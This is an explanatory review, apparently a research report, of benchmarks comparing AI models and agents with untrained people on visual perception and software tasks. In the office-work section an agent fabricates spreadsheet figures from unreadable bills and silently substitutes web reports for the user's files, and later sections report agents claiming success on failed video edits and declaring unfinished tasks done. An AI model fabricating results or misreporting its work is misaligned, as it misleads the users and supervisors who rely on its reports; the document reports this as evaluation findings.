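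Astra is surprisingly bad at counting, given how well it finds individual objects. In the survey by Rasheed and colleagues, it scored 89.1 at drawing boxes around objects in flat images, compared with 78.4 for a specialized detection model. It seems to struggle partly with getting from the objects to a total. This fits the finding that Astra counts better when it first marks each object with a tool, which added at most 20% to the cost. An agent that uses such a tool may therefore count much better than the same model answering directly.

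### Reading what is there, and seeing which way things face

Models match people at reading ordinary text, but they can misread unexpected text. In one picture from HumanSightBench, a speech bubble shaped like an explosion contains the letters "cirto". Four models had three tries each, and all 12 answers were "grito", the Spanish word for a shout. Su and colleagues attribute this to the models replacing the written text with the word that the context suggests.

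This kind of error matters for checking because a proofreader has to notice when the printed word differs from the intended one. If an agent misspells a heading on a poster and then reads the poster back, it may read the heading as correct. Su and colleagues acknowledge that one example can't show how often this happens. But the best score on reading exact text was only 45.3%, so models have trouble with at least some text that people can read within a minute.

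Two more examples involve seeing a picture as a whole. In one, zigzag stripes hide a panda. A person sees the outline, but the models answered cat, tiger or fox, apparently because they relied on local details such as the shape of an ear. In the other, a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. In all 12 answers, the models said it was looking at the viewer, because they treated the direction of the head as the direction of the eyes.

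Astra scored only 56.5% on HumanSightBench's questions about direction and viewpoint, even with three tries, although it matched people in 2D spatial reasoning in the survey. The two tests use different questions, and HumanSightBench excluded those that models found easy. Astra probably handles most flat spatial problems as well as people do but still fails on some that people find simple.

### Judging what a scene implies

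People also see things that a picture only implies, such as whether a van would fit into a parking space, or that a man has stopped running because he has missed his bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 288 tasks about images and 234 about videos. The answers are free text, and another AI model marks them against a list of required points.

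The human writers had to create tasks that needed no special knowledge and that couldn't be solved just by seeing a close-up of the right spot. Three rounds of reviewers then checked each task, and all of them had to agree on the answer. Of 3,466 tasks, 522 passed. The reviewers rejected tasks for being ambiguous or for testing only eyesight, whereas Su and colleagues also removed questions because models could solve them.

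Twenty people answered 93.1% of the tasks correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%. Without the images and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing from the wording explains little of its success. Scale Labs, which runs the public leaderboard, has since listed a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, in first place with 55.4%. The margin of error is about four points for both models, so they are effectively tied.

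The human score needs two qualifications. The 20 people worked for a professional data-labelling company, so they were probably more used to looking closely at images than most people. Reviewers had also agreed unanimously on every task, so a high human score was likely. Neither qualification comes close to explaining a gap of almost 40 points.

People reported being unsure on 63 of the 522 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the rest.

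Guo and colleagues sort the tasks into four domains:

| Domain | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and sequences of events | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Physical space | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Patterns and context | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. It was also marginally the hardest for people, so Astra trails people by only slightly more there (43 points) than in physical space (41 points). Guo and colleagues treat their results on intentions and beliefs as a measure of agreement with the annotators. Nobody can check what a stranger in a video clip was really thinking, and people from another culture might read some of the scenes differently.

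On tasks about physical space, the models have very different weak points. At its highest effort setting, Astra got 22% of the tasks about whether something is within reach right, while Claude Opus 5.5, which is worse overall, got 59%. The test's 11 subgroups of this kind average only about 47 tasks each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large suggests that a second model could sometimes catch what the first one misses.

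Although the test excludes questions of pure eyesight, 53% of the models' failures came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the way it faces. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture doesn't show, such as an earlier event or a motive. Only 5% were errors in logic. Much of the human lead on this test may therefore come from the same model weaknesses that appear in simpler tests of direction and shape.

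Twenty-three of the 25 models scored lower on video than on still images, by 7.3 points on average, while people scored only about two points lower. The models' scores also depend on how much of a video the harness passes to them. Astra scored 17.9 points higher when it received up to 500 frames per clip instead of 10.

### What changes when the model can look again

These results mostly come from models that answer a question once. An agent can also crop a picture, enlarge part of it or step through a video, so Guo and colleagues reran 388 of their tasks with models in coding harnesses.

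Every model tested scored higher with the harness. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7%. The best result was 59.3%, from GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In Claude Code, the extra looking meant that a task typically took 57 to 72 steps, for questions that people are supposed to answer more or less at a glance.

A second look helped with some errors much more than others. Across four combinations of model and harness, failures from a missed clue fell from 154 to 110, and failures from misjudging size or fit fell from 137 to 105. Failures from misjudging depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. In these cases, the model treats two things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space, as if a lamp post behind a parked car were standing on the car's roof. Enlarging the picture doesn't help, because the enlarged picture is still flat.

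More thinking does not reliably help either. On tasks about what happened before a picture was taken, Astra scored 64% at the second-lowest of its four effort settings and 50% at the next one up. Some agents also abandoned a correct first impression after further reasoning, and failed runs took a median of 81 steps, compared with 67 for successful ones.

### Right once or right every time

A person who relies on an agent needs it to get simple things right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures this with 544 very easy questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

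The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. In the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that a model would look absurd for failing. At least one of five older models also had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. By November, the top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, and all five solved every question family when one success in four tries was enough. On the strict score, they averaged 85.8%.

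*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%.

Astra's errors must cluster in a few families of questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time, but its actual score is 92.4%. People supervising Astra can watch for these questions if they know which kinds it fails, but asking it again will often produce the same mistake.

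According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 73% of wrong answers are errors of visual perception, although only 316 of the 544 questions include an image. A question with an image is therefore at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. Of all wrong answers, 31% misjudge a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscount objects. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors in text.

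People are not clearly better on this exam. Faisal reports that four people tried each original question, and that a question was kept only if at least three got it right. They averaged 90.8% on a single try, seven points below GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough, because the human figure appears to cover only the original questions, while the model's covers all 544. If the human figure describes the questions that were kept, more than a third of those questions had one wrong answer among the four.

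Faisal gives no strict score for people. If their mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since they would find some questions trivial every time. The exam shows that the models are unreliable on easy questions, but not that an untrained person would be more reliable.

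## Where do untrained people beat agents at using software?

The clearest case is GauntletBench, a June 2026 test in which non-experts completed over 80% of tasks in unfamiliar professional programs, while the best agent completed 19.1%. Hardly any other tests of software use compare agents with untrained people, but several show how agents fail in visual programs. A person could avoid some of those failures without training.

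### Unfamiliar professional programs

Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Running the Gauntlet* that most tests of agents use popular programs and fairly simple tasks, so the best agents now score too high for the tests to show their limits. Scores elsewhere support this, such as Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of short desktop tasks that rarely involve more than one or two applications.

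GauntletBench instead uses five less common kinds of web application: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Each has 20 tasks that depend heavily on vision. The tasks target three abilities that Vysotskyi and colleagues think other tests neglect, namely following change over time, understanding graphics and reasoning in three dimensions. A program grades the results.

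One hypothetical task is to trim a video clip so that it starts just as a door opens. A person who has never edited video can drag the start marker back and forth until it sits where the door begins to move. An agent that works from screenshots gets a series of stills, and the right moment may fall between two of them.

The gap of more than 60 points is far too large to be luck, because on 100 tasks chance would typically shift the agent's score by about four points.

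It is less clear how well the human score represents someone opening these programs for the first time. In their abstract, Vysotskyi and colleagues describe the people only as non-expert annotators and don't say how many took part, how long they had, or whether they got a tutorial or practice. Someone could spend an afternoon learning a circuit design program and still be a non-expert on circuits. Such preparation probably couldn't explain the whole gap, but a true beginner might score well below 80%.

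The abstract also has no scores for individual applications. People could reach 80% overall by completing every task in four of the programs and none in the fifth. So the result shows a large human lead across the set, but it doesn't establish a lead in circuit design or any other single program.

The agents in this test also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better. Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games shows that unfamiliar settings don't necessarily stop newer models.

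### Short tasks that agents find hard

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the paper on the benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, examines whether the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents.

The researchers measured how difficult a task was for people by estimating how long it would take a skilled user. Two annotators each gave a time range, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 30 to 60, the midpoints would be 20 and 45, and the estimate would be √(20 × 45) = 30 minutes. Tasks estimated at under 30 minutes counted as easy for people, and tasks estimated at over two hours counted as hard.

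A task counted as easy for agents if the five models' average partial score on it was above 70%, and hard if the average was below 30%.

Tasks that were harder for people were mostly harder for agents too. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that were medium for people. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were medium and 44.4% were hard.

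Those last percentages must describe only nine tasks that were easy for people, because no other number fits the benchmark's total of 108. Of those nine, one was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard. Also, the time estimates are for skilled users, not untrained ones.

The agents' average probably also understates how well the best agents did. Two of the five models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, averaged only about 22% across the benchmark. Even if the other three models did a task perfectly, it would count as easy only if those two averaged more than 25% on it.

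Completion rates for single models avoid this problem. The table shows how often two of the stronger models passed every checkpoint.

| Estimated time for a skilled person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

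Longer tasks were clearly harder, but both models also failed at least three-quarters of the shortest ones. Part of the reason is that full completion is a strict standard, since tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The XLANG researchers think the short tasks were still hard because of what they involve. A person can close a moving pop-up or watch an edited video to check that it came out right, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can do neither reliably.

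### A pop-up that keeps moving

One of these tasks is to book a hotel on TravelHub, an imitation of a travel site such as Booking.com. A promotional pop-up appears at a random place on the screen and keeps moving, and the user has to close it before booking. A person follows it with the mouse and clicks the cross.

An agent typically clicks where the cross used to be. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model correctly finds the cross and outputs a click at that point, but the pop-up moves before the harness carries out the click. The same thing happens with the next screenshot. If the pop-up moved in a straight line at 40 pixels a second and the model took ten seconds to respond, the click would land 400 pixels from the cross.

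The XLANG researchers seem to overstate the problem when they describe some tasks of this kind as structurally impossible for agents that work from screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in this task and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 completed three of the benchmark's six tasks in which the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its action.

An agent can also succeed without reacting quickly. One of the six tasks is the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player has to jump over obstacles in time. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. That works for someone who only wants a high score, but it isn't evidence that the model can watch a moving screen and respond, and the researchers did not count it as such.

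### How agents turn visual work into code

Agents also take this kind of detour in ordinary office work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people and agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. It uses 48 recordings of qualified freelancers, three for each task, and 64 recordings of four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on two different models.

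People and agents broke the work into similar steps, 83% of which matched, but they used different tools to carry them out. People used visual programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents used programming tools 93.8% of the time, even for design. One agent drew a company's landing page with a basic Python image library, and another wrote it in HTML.

Code is often better than manual work. For example, a script can clean 10,000 rows of data faster than a person, and with fewer mistakes. On tasks where both people and agents succeeded, agents took 88.3% less time. But agents' overall success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's.

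Code doesn't help an agent when the information it needs is only visible in a picture. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It failed to extract them, made up plausible numbers instead, and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. In another, an agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Both results could look finished, and a supervisor would have to check the spreadsheet against the bills to discover that the numbers were invented.

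Reading a total from a bill takes no training, so this failure is relevant to untrained people even though the study's workers were professionals. The agent's mistake came at least partly from a poor choice of method. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how people had done the task, it opened the bills one at a time, copied the figures and got the answer right. The study also tested 2025 agents, and the best models now read ordinary text about as well as people do.

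Only some newer models still prefer code. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in 77 of the 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15. Opus more often clicked through the program or combined clicking with code. Avoiding the screen may have helped GPT-5.5. It had trouble reading the screen in 22 tasks, compared with 50 for Opus, and its partial score on tasks that need precise placement was 51.2%, compared with 43.9% for Opus. The two models differ in many other ways, so their methods may not explain these results.

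Three other OSWorld 2.0 tasks show what can go wrong when the result has to be visual:

- **Rebuilding a part:** The agent had to recreate a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, from an engineering drawing. It read the sizes of the holes from the drawing and wrote a Python script to build the shape. After 202 steps it had a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry, and scored 35%.
- **Copying an animation:** GPT-5.5 watched a video tutorial on making one slide morph into the next. It understood the effect, but it produced a series of finished pictures where the task required objects that the user could still edit.
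- **Hiding spiders:** The agent had to black out every spider in a clip from a video game. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the right number of frames, but it missed a spider and blacked out parts of the background.

An untrained person's chances of success would vary widely across these tasks. Few people could rebuild the bracket, because reading an engineering drawing takes training. The flaw in the animation might not be visible until someone tried to change a slide. But most people could see that a spider was still there, even if they didn't know how to remove it.

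Some failures also depend on what the test allows. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on a computer set up with one person's data. Claude models sometimes lost marks because they ran a command to read an application's data when the grading required an action in the application itself. A user who wanted only the information might not have minded.

### Finished work that the agent has not checked

People who edit by hand see the result change as they work, so they check it constantly. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who produces the same result with code has to open it afterwards to check it. Agents often don't do this check well. In OSWorld 2.0, the four models the researchers analysed stopped too early, or declared a task finished when it wasn't, in 75 to 83% of their runs. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

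Newer agents have the same problem in video editing. *Timeline-Bench* (September 2026) gives agents raw footage to edit into a finished video. Agents reported full success in 93% of all runs, and in 95.5% of the runs where the edit failed a test. A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from an agent's report of success.

Automatic tests don't solve this either. When human editors rejected a video by one of the six highest-rated agents, only 10% of their notes named a defect that a content test could catch, such as repeated footage or a sound glitch. The agents were weaker at rhythm, shot choice and finishing, which someone has to watch the video to judge. The judges were editors, though, so this doesn't show that an untrained viewer would notice the same weaknesses. *GoldiBench* (2026) tests the related skill of judging how strong an effect should be in professional editing programs,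 and its subtitle, "Right Tools, Wrong Amount", describes the agents' problem.

### Low scores that don't involve untrained people

Some well-known low scores for agents are little evidence about untrained people, because they come from comparisons with professionals. The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Most people without professional training might have done no better than even the 2025 agent.

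The overall OSWorld 2.0 results have the same limit. In the June paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The XLANG researchers had two people work through each task to confirm it was possible, but the annotators who created most of the tasks had first studied the software through tutorials and official documentation. Someone who had never used FreeCAD or a music notation program might complete few of the tasks that involve them.

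ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark, tests everyday requests to AI assistants. Its 100 scenarios contain emails, spreadsheets, receipts and documents that sometimes conflict, with a median of 188 files each. According to *ShellBench*, Radar Digital's news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. The report includes no human score.

Agents failed many everyday requests for reasons that had little to do with getting the answer wrong, so these failures don't show that people would do better. In one scenario, agents had to choose a restaurant that fitted a budget, opening hours and dietary needs. They picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but met all of the task's requirements in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the agent didn't name the documents behind its choice. Many people would leave those out too, so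 an untrained person could score above or below 62.5%.

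## Why do models miss what people can see?

The most likely explanation is that models often fail to look back at a picture for the detail a question depends on. Longer reasoning has barely helped in tests. Tools help much more, but an agent that sees poorly also has trouble noticing when its tools have gone wrong. Other explanations have some support too. Models seem to rely on texture more than people do, and some pictures are hard for everyone.

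### From picture to tokens to words

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. For images, an encoder usually cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. With patches 28 pixels wide and high, a screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels would become 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. The encoder does this once, and the tokens stay the same while the model works on the question.

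The model can lose detail when it encodes an image or when it reasons about it. A gap of three pixels between two circles fills only a small part of one patch, and the numbers that encode that patch may not capture it. If they don't, the model can't recover the gap from those tokens, however long it reasons. Even if the tokens contain the detail, the model may lose it later, because models reason largely in words. It may in effect describe the picture to itself and then reason from the description.

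A description is enough for many pictures. Someone who hears that sales rose from 20 to 35 can answer most questions about a simple sales chart, which may be part of the reason models do so well on charts and documents. But few people could describe a tangle of ropes over the phone well enough for a friend to work out where the green one ends. "It starts at the top left, goes under two others and finishes near the bottom" may be true, but the friend still wouldn't know which way to turn at each crossing. Twenty scattered dots are just as hard to describe, because they have 40 coordinates and 190 pairwise relations (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and a short summary must leave out nearly all of them.

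People solve such problems by looking at the image repeatedly, using what they see each time to decide where to look next. Researchers call this active observation. To trace a rope, for example, people follow it to a crossing, look closely to see which strand is on top, and then move on to the next crossing.

A model could do something similar without a new picture. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that a model can shift its attention among the visual tokens as it reasons, so that an early finding affects which tokens it uses next. Models may therefore be able to look again even though the encoder runs only once. The researchers built a benchmark, ActiveVision, to test whether models do this.

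### What ActiveVision tests

ActiveVision, published in July 2026, has 17 tasks of three kinds:

- **Scanning (five tasks):** Count things spread over the whole picture, such as separate areas of grassland in an aerial photo or closed loops in a tangle.
- **Tracing (five tasks):** Follow a route step by step, such as a rope through its crossings or a path through a maze.
- **Comparing (seven tasks):** Match a shape or pattern in one place against others elsewhere, such as counting the fabric patches that have the same outline as a template.

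A program first draws each picture from random positions, shapes and curves, so the exact answer is known in advance and no everyday word describes the shapes. An image generator then redraws it as a realistic photo, and has to keep every position, count and connection. For example, a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints, and tangled loops become ropes on driftwood. The generator could have spoiled some items by adding or moving a line, but people rarely disagreed with the answer key, which suggests that few items were spoiled.

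The test has 85 items, five per task, and an answer must match exactly. Three people each did all 85 without help, taking about 34 seconds per item. They averaged 96.1%, with scores from 94.1% to 97.6%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine items (10.6%) at its highest effort setting. The table compares people with three of the models.

| Kind of task | People | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Fable 5 |
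|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 95% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Tracing | 100% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Comparing | 94% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| All 85 items | 96.1% | 10.6% | 8.2% | 3.5% |

The six models gave only 30 correct answers in total, so at least 55 of the 85 items received no correct answer. Combined, the models did worst at tracing, where the three people made no mistakes.

These scores are probably out of date for the best models. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It did not include GPT-6 Astra, which was far better than its predecessor at tracing lines on HumanSightBench. The study is more useful for showing how the models failed and how more time or tools affected their performance.

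### Three ways of failing

Zhang, Tao and colleagues pooled 18 runs of five models at different effort settings and looked at the wrong answers.

In the counting tasks, the models reported too few objects, and they missed a larger share as the true number rose. For example, a model might report 7 objects when there are 8, but only 12 when there are 20. This pattern fits a model that estimates from a general impression of the picture, because someone who counted area by area would miss roughly the same share each time.

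Three of the tasks require tracing a route and giving an ordered list, such as the labels along a rope. None of the models' 270 attempts (15 routes in 18 runs) was completely right. One wrong step makes the whole list wrong, but this strict marking doesn't explain the results, because most attempts went wrong within the first one or two steps and even the shortest route has six.

The models tended to answer "same" when comparing pictures. In two of the tasks, they had to name the panels that differed between two sets. Across the 18 runs, they missed 73 to 100% of the real differences and wrongly flagged 0 to 21% of the identical panels.

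On these two tasks, GPT-5.5 with no reasoning reported 27% of the real differences and wrongly reported differences in 21% of the identical panels, barely better than guessing. At medium reasoning effort and above, it reported no differences. More reasoning raised its threshold for reporting a difference but didn't improve its ability to detect one.

### Do models need longer to think?

More reasoning raised the models' scores little or not at all, which suggests that they weren't simply hurrying. GPT-5.5 got two items right at its lowest effort setting and nine at its highest, while its cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. This matches what Kelly and colleagues found for visual errors on very easy questions.

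GPT-5.5 with no reasoning also solved no more items with the pictures than without them. It got two of the 85 right both times.

This is good evidence against haste as the main cause, but it doesn't show where the detail gets lost. The encoder may drop it, or the tokens may contain it but the model may fail to use it. In either case, a model that misreads the first crossing of a rope will follow the wrong rope, even if it reasons at length. ActiveVision measures only final answers, so it can't separate these two causes.

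### Do they need tools?

A coding agent can also enlarge part of a picture, separate the colours, or write a program that counts the connected regions. Zhang, Tao and colleagues therefore gave the same 85 items to three coding agents, each working in a fresh environment that contained only the picture and the question.

| | Correct | Time per item | Computing cost per item | Tool calls per item |
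|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 | 39 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 | 34 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 | 53 |
| Three people | 96.1% | 0.56 minutes | none | 0 |

Fable 5 solved three items without tools and 43 with them. It was among the weakest models when it had to rely on sight, so its skill at writing code probably made up for some of what it couldn't see. But even with tools, it failed about half the items and took 19.6 hours to complete the test, while each person took 31 to 69 minutes.

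The agents did best at comparing, scoring between 43 and 66%. A short program can do much of the comparison. To count the copies of a shape, for example, it can cut out the template and measure how well each candidate matches.

Tracing was much harder to turn into code. Codex solved one of the 25 tracing items, the same number as GPT-5.5 without tools. Claude Code solved three with Opus 4.8 and ten with Fable 5. No agent solved any of the five items about counting tangled loops. Where two ropes cross, a program has to determine which strand continues on the other side, and a shadow or a rough patch of rope can easily make it choose the wrong one.

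About half of the agents' tool calls ran code and the other half dealt with images. The agents therefore had many opportunities to look again, but these were evidently not enough. Newer models may make better use of them.

### Why agents trust code that has gone wrong

Standard image-processing programs work best on clean pictures. Realistic textures cause errors in their output, and the wrong answers look as definite as correct ones.

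One ActiveVision item, for example, shows a network of lines on cobblestones, and the task is to count the areas that the lines enclose. Codex chose a sensible method. In a connected network whose lines meet only at nodes, the number of enclosed areas is

areas = lines − nodes + 1.

A triangle has three lines and three nodes, so it encloses 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 area. The network in the picture has 77 lines and 68 nodes, so the right answer is 10. But the program that separated the network from the cobblestones detected only 67 lines and 56 nodes, so Codex answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. Codex used the right formula and did the arithmetic correctly. Both counts were too low, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the answer was off by only 2 and looked reasonable.

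An agent can catch such an error only by comparing the program's output with the picture, which takes the kind of looking it is bad at. In a hedge maze, Claude Code's program classified a shadowed hedge as part of the path. The agent coloured in the program's route, wrote that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong pair of openings. In another item, Codex's tracing program jumped from one strand to another where they crossed, then stopped early. The agent noticed neither mistake and submitted the shortened route. Zhang, Tao and colleagues remark that a glance at the agent's own marked-up picture would have exposed the error in both cases.

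Checking a marked-up picture is often easier than solving the original problem. To check the maze, you only have to look for a place where the coloured route runs through a hedge. This may partly explain why tools help as much as they do. But an agent's statement that it has inspected its result is weak evidence if the inspection depends on sight. The marked-up picture is more useful to a supervisor, who can look at it directly.

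### Is the problem seeing or planning?

A model that fails to get through a maze may perceive the walls correctly but plan the route badly. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this by giving models four puzzles, including a maze and a sliding-block puzzle, both as images and as text drawn with typed characters. The text versions kept the same rules and solutions but didn't require an image encoder.

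GPT-5 did much better on most of the typed versions, often with three to four times the success rate. It could usually plan a solution when the positions were typed out, so its main difficulty was reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and changed little on the other two, so planning may have limited it as well.

Typed characters help models only when they make the layout clear. In a puzzle that involved correcting an equation made of matchsticks, every model did better with the picture than with the typed version. The typed characters formed large, irregular digits, which were probably harder for the models to read than the drawing.

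Wang, Zhang and colleagues also removed the written messages that told a model when a move had failed, such as when it hit a wall. The picture still showed that nothing had moved, but average performance fell for all four models tested. An agent in a visual program often gets no such message. If it drags a crop handle to the wrong place, the program shows the wrong crop and reports no error.

Looking again can also hurt a model's performance, because each look adds another picture to the record. The models generally benefited from keeping up to about four turns of the record, but did worse when they kept all of it. Both findings come from old models, so the size of these effects may have changed.

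### Shapes that only movement reveals

Some things can't be seen in any single picture, such as a camouflaged insect that may disappear against bark until it moves. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MVCAP-Bench, a set of three-second videos in which some moving dots form a word, an object or a walking figure, and other moving dots surround it. Each video comes with six possible answers. People answered 99.6% correctly, while the best agent scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing.

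On its own, that result could mean that the agents don't recognize a shape made of dots, or that they have trouble with the web page or the form of the question. The researchers therefore made a second version with the same shapes, questions, answer choices and web page, but without the background dots. They conclude from the comparison that the moving background causes most of the difficulty, and that the page and the answer format are not enough to explain it.

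The control separates recognizing a shape from picking it out by its movement, two abilities that people use together without noticing. The agents are weak mainly at the second, at least partly because of the input they receive. An agent that works from occasional screenshots gets frames that each look like scattered dots. Studying one frame more carefully can't help, because a single frame doesn't show which dots move together. To find those, the agent would have to match the dots across many frames.

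### What people and models both find hard

A study of visual search gives some reason to doubt that models are as unlike people as the evidence so far suggests. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people and three models look for a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes, among 4 to 256 objects. Half the pictures contained no such object.

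Each of the nine kinds of search had a flat and a three-dimensional version. In the easiest, the target was the only yellow object. In harder ones, some other objects shared its colour and others its shape, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it.

Human and model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 across the 18 versions. A value of 1 would mean that the searches had the same order of difficulty for people and models. The models' error rates correlated even more strongly with people's response times, at 0.91. The models were also good at the easy searches, making errors less than 5% of the time when colour alone identified the target, however many objects there were.

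This counts against the idea that models' failures are entirely different from people's. Part of the difficulty comes from the pictures, since features that make a search harder for people, such as many similar objects, tend to make it harder for models too. But the correlation doesn't show that people and models are equally accurate, because the order of difficulty could be the same even if one group made five times as many mistakes. It also doesn't show that they search in the same way, and three other results suggest that they don't.

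First, in all but the easiest searches, people took longer when there was no target, and they were also more accurate. They kept looking until they were fairly sure. The models gave a single answer and couldn't keep looking, and in hard searches they tended to give the same answer whatever the picture showed. In one kind of search, they were wrong more than half the time when the target was absent from the largest displays, but at most 9% of the time when it was present. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they were almost always right when the target was absent, but missed up to 79% of targets.

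This resembles the "same" answers in ActiveVision. It may also be related to the opposite error in *ScreenProof*, where Claude Opus 5.5 reported faults on most clean pages. A model that can't make out the detail still has to answer, and its usual answer seems to vary with the task.

Second, replacing some of the objects with blue circles made the search easier for people and harder for the models. In the original version with 128 objects, the yellow square is among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares, so someone who ignores everything blue still has 65 objects to check. In the changed version, it is among 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles, so ignoring blue leaves only 43. People probably used this shortcut. The models made more errors on the changed version, so they apparently didn't narrow the search this way.

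Third, people did somewhat better when the target was near the centre of the screen, where they had started looking, while the models' accuracy hardly depended on the target's position. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' one-sided answers come from how they decide, since a blind spot in part of the picture would have produced more errors there.

The study tested only three small Google models from 2025, without extended reasoning, so it is much stronger evidence about people than about current frontier models.

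### Outlines and textures

When a model fails to recognize a silhouette, the features it has learned to use are a more likely cause than not looking again, since people can recognize silhouettes at a glance.

A September 2026 *iScience* study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some kept only a texture, such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall outline. All the networks did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The researchers attribute this to the networks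 relying on local detail and surface patterns, while people give priority to the whole shape.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) describes a related experiment using objects with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, as if a chair had the skin of an orange. When only the outline showed the shape, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, and five leading networks did so in 35%. People were told whether to name the shape or the surface, but the networks weren't. Counting either answer as correct would raise the networks' score to only 61%.

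These results fit the mistakes that Su and colleagues found with the hidden panda, but they are less direct evidence about agents. A network that sorts pictures into categories is much simpler than a frontier model, which may be able to work out an outline from other clues even if it can't recognize it at first.

### What better training can change

Active observation may matter less than ActiveVision suggests if a model can learn the same skills without it. Doshi (2025) studied how networks join short, aligned edges into one long contour, which is part of what a person does when following a line. The networks processed each picture in a single pass, with no way to go back. Ordinary training in object recognition didn't teach them to join the edges as people do, but further training on the task did, so a single pass is enough for at least this skill.

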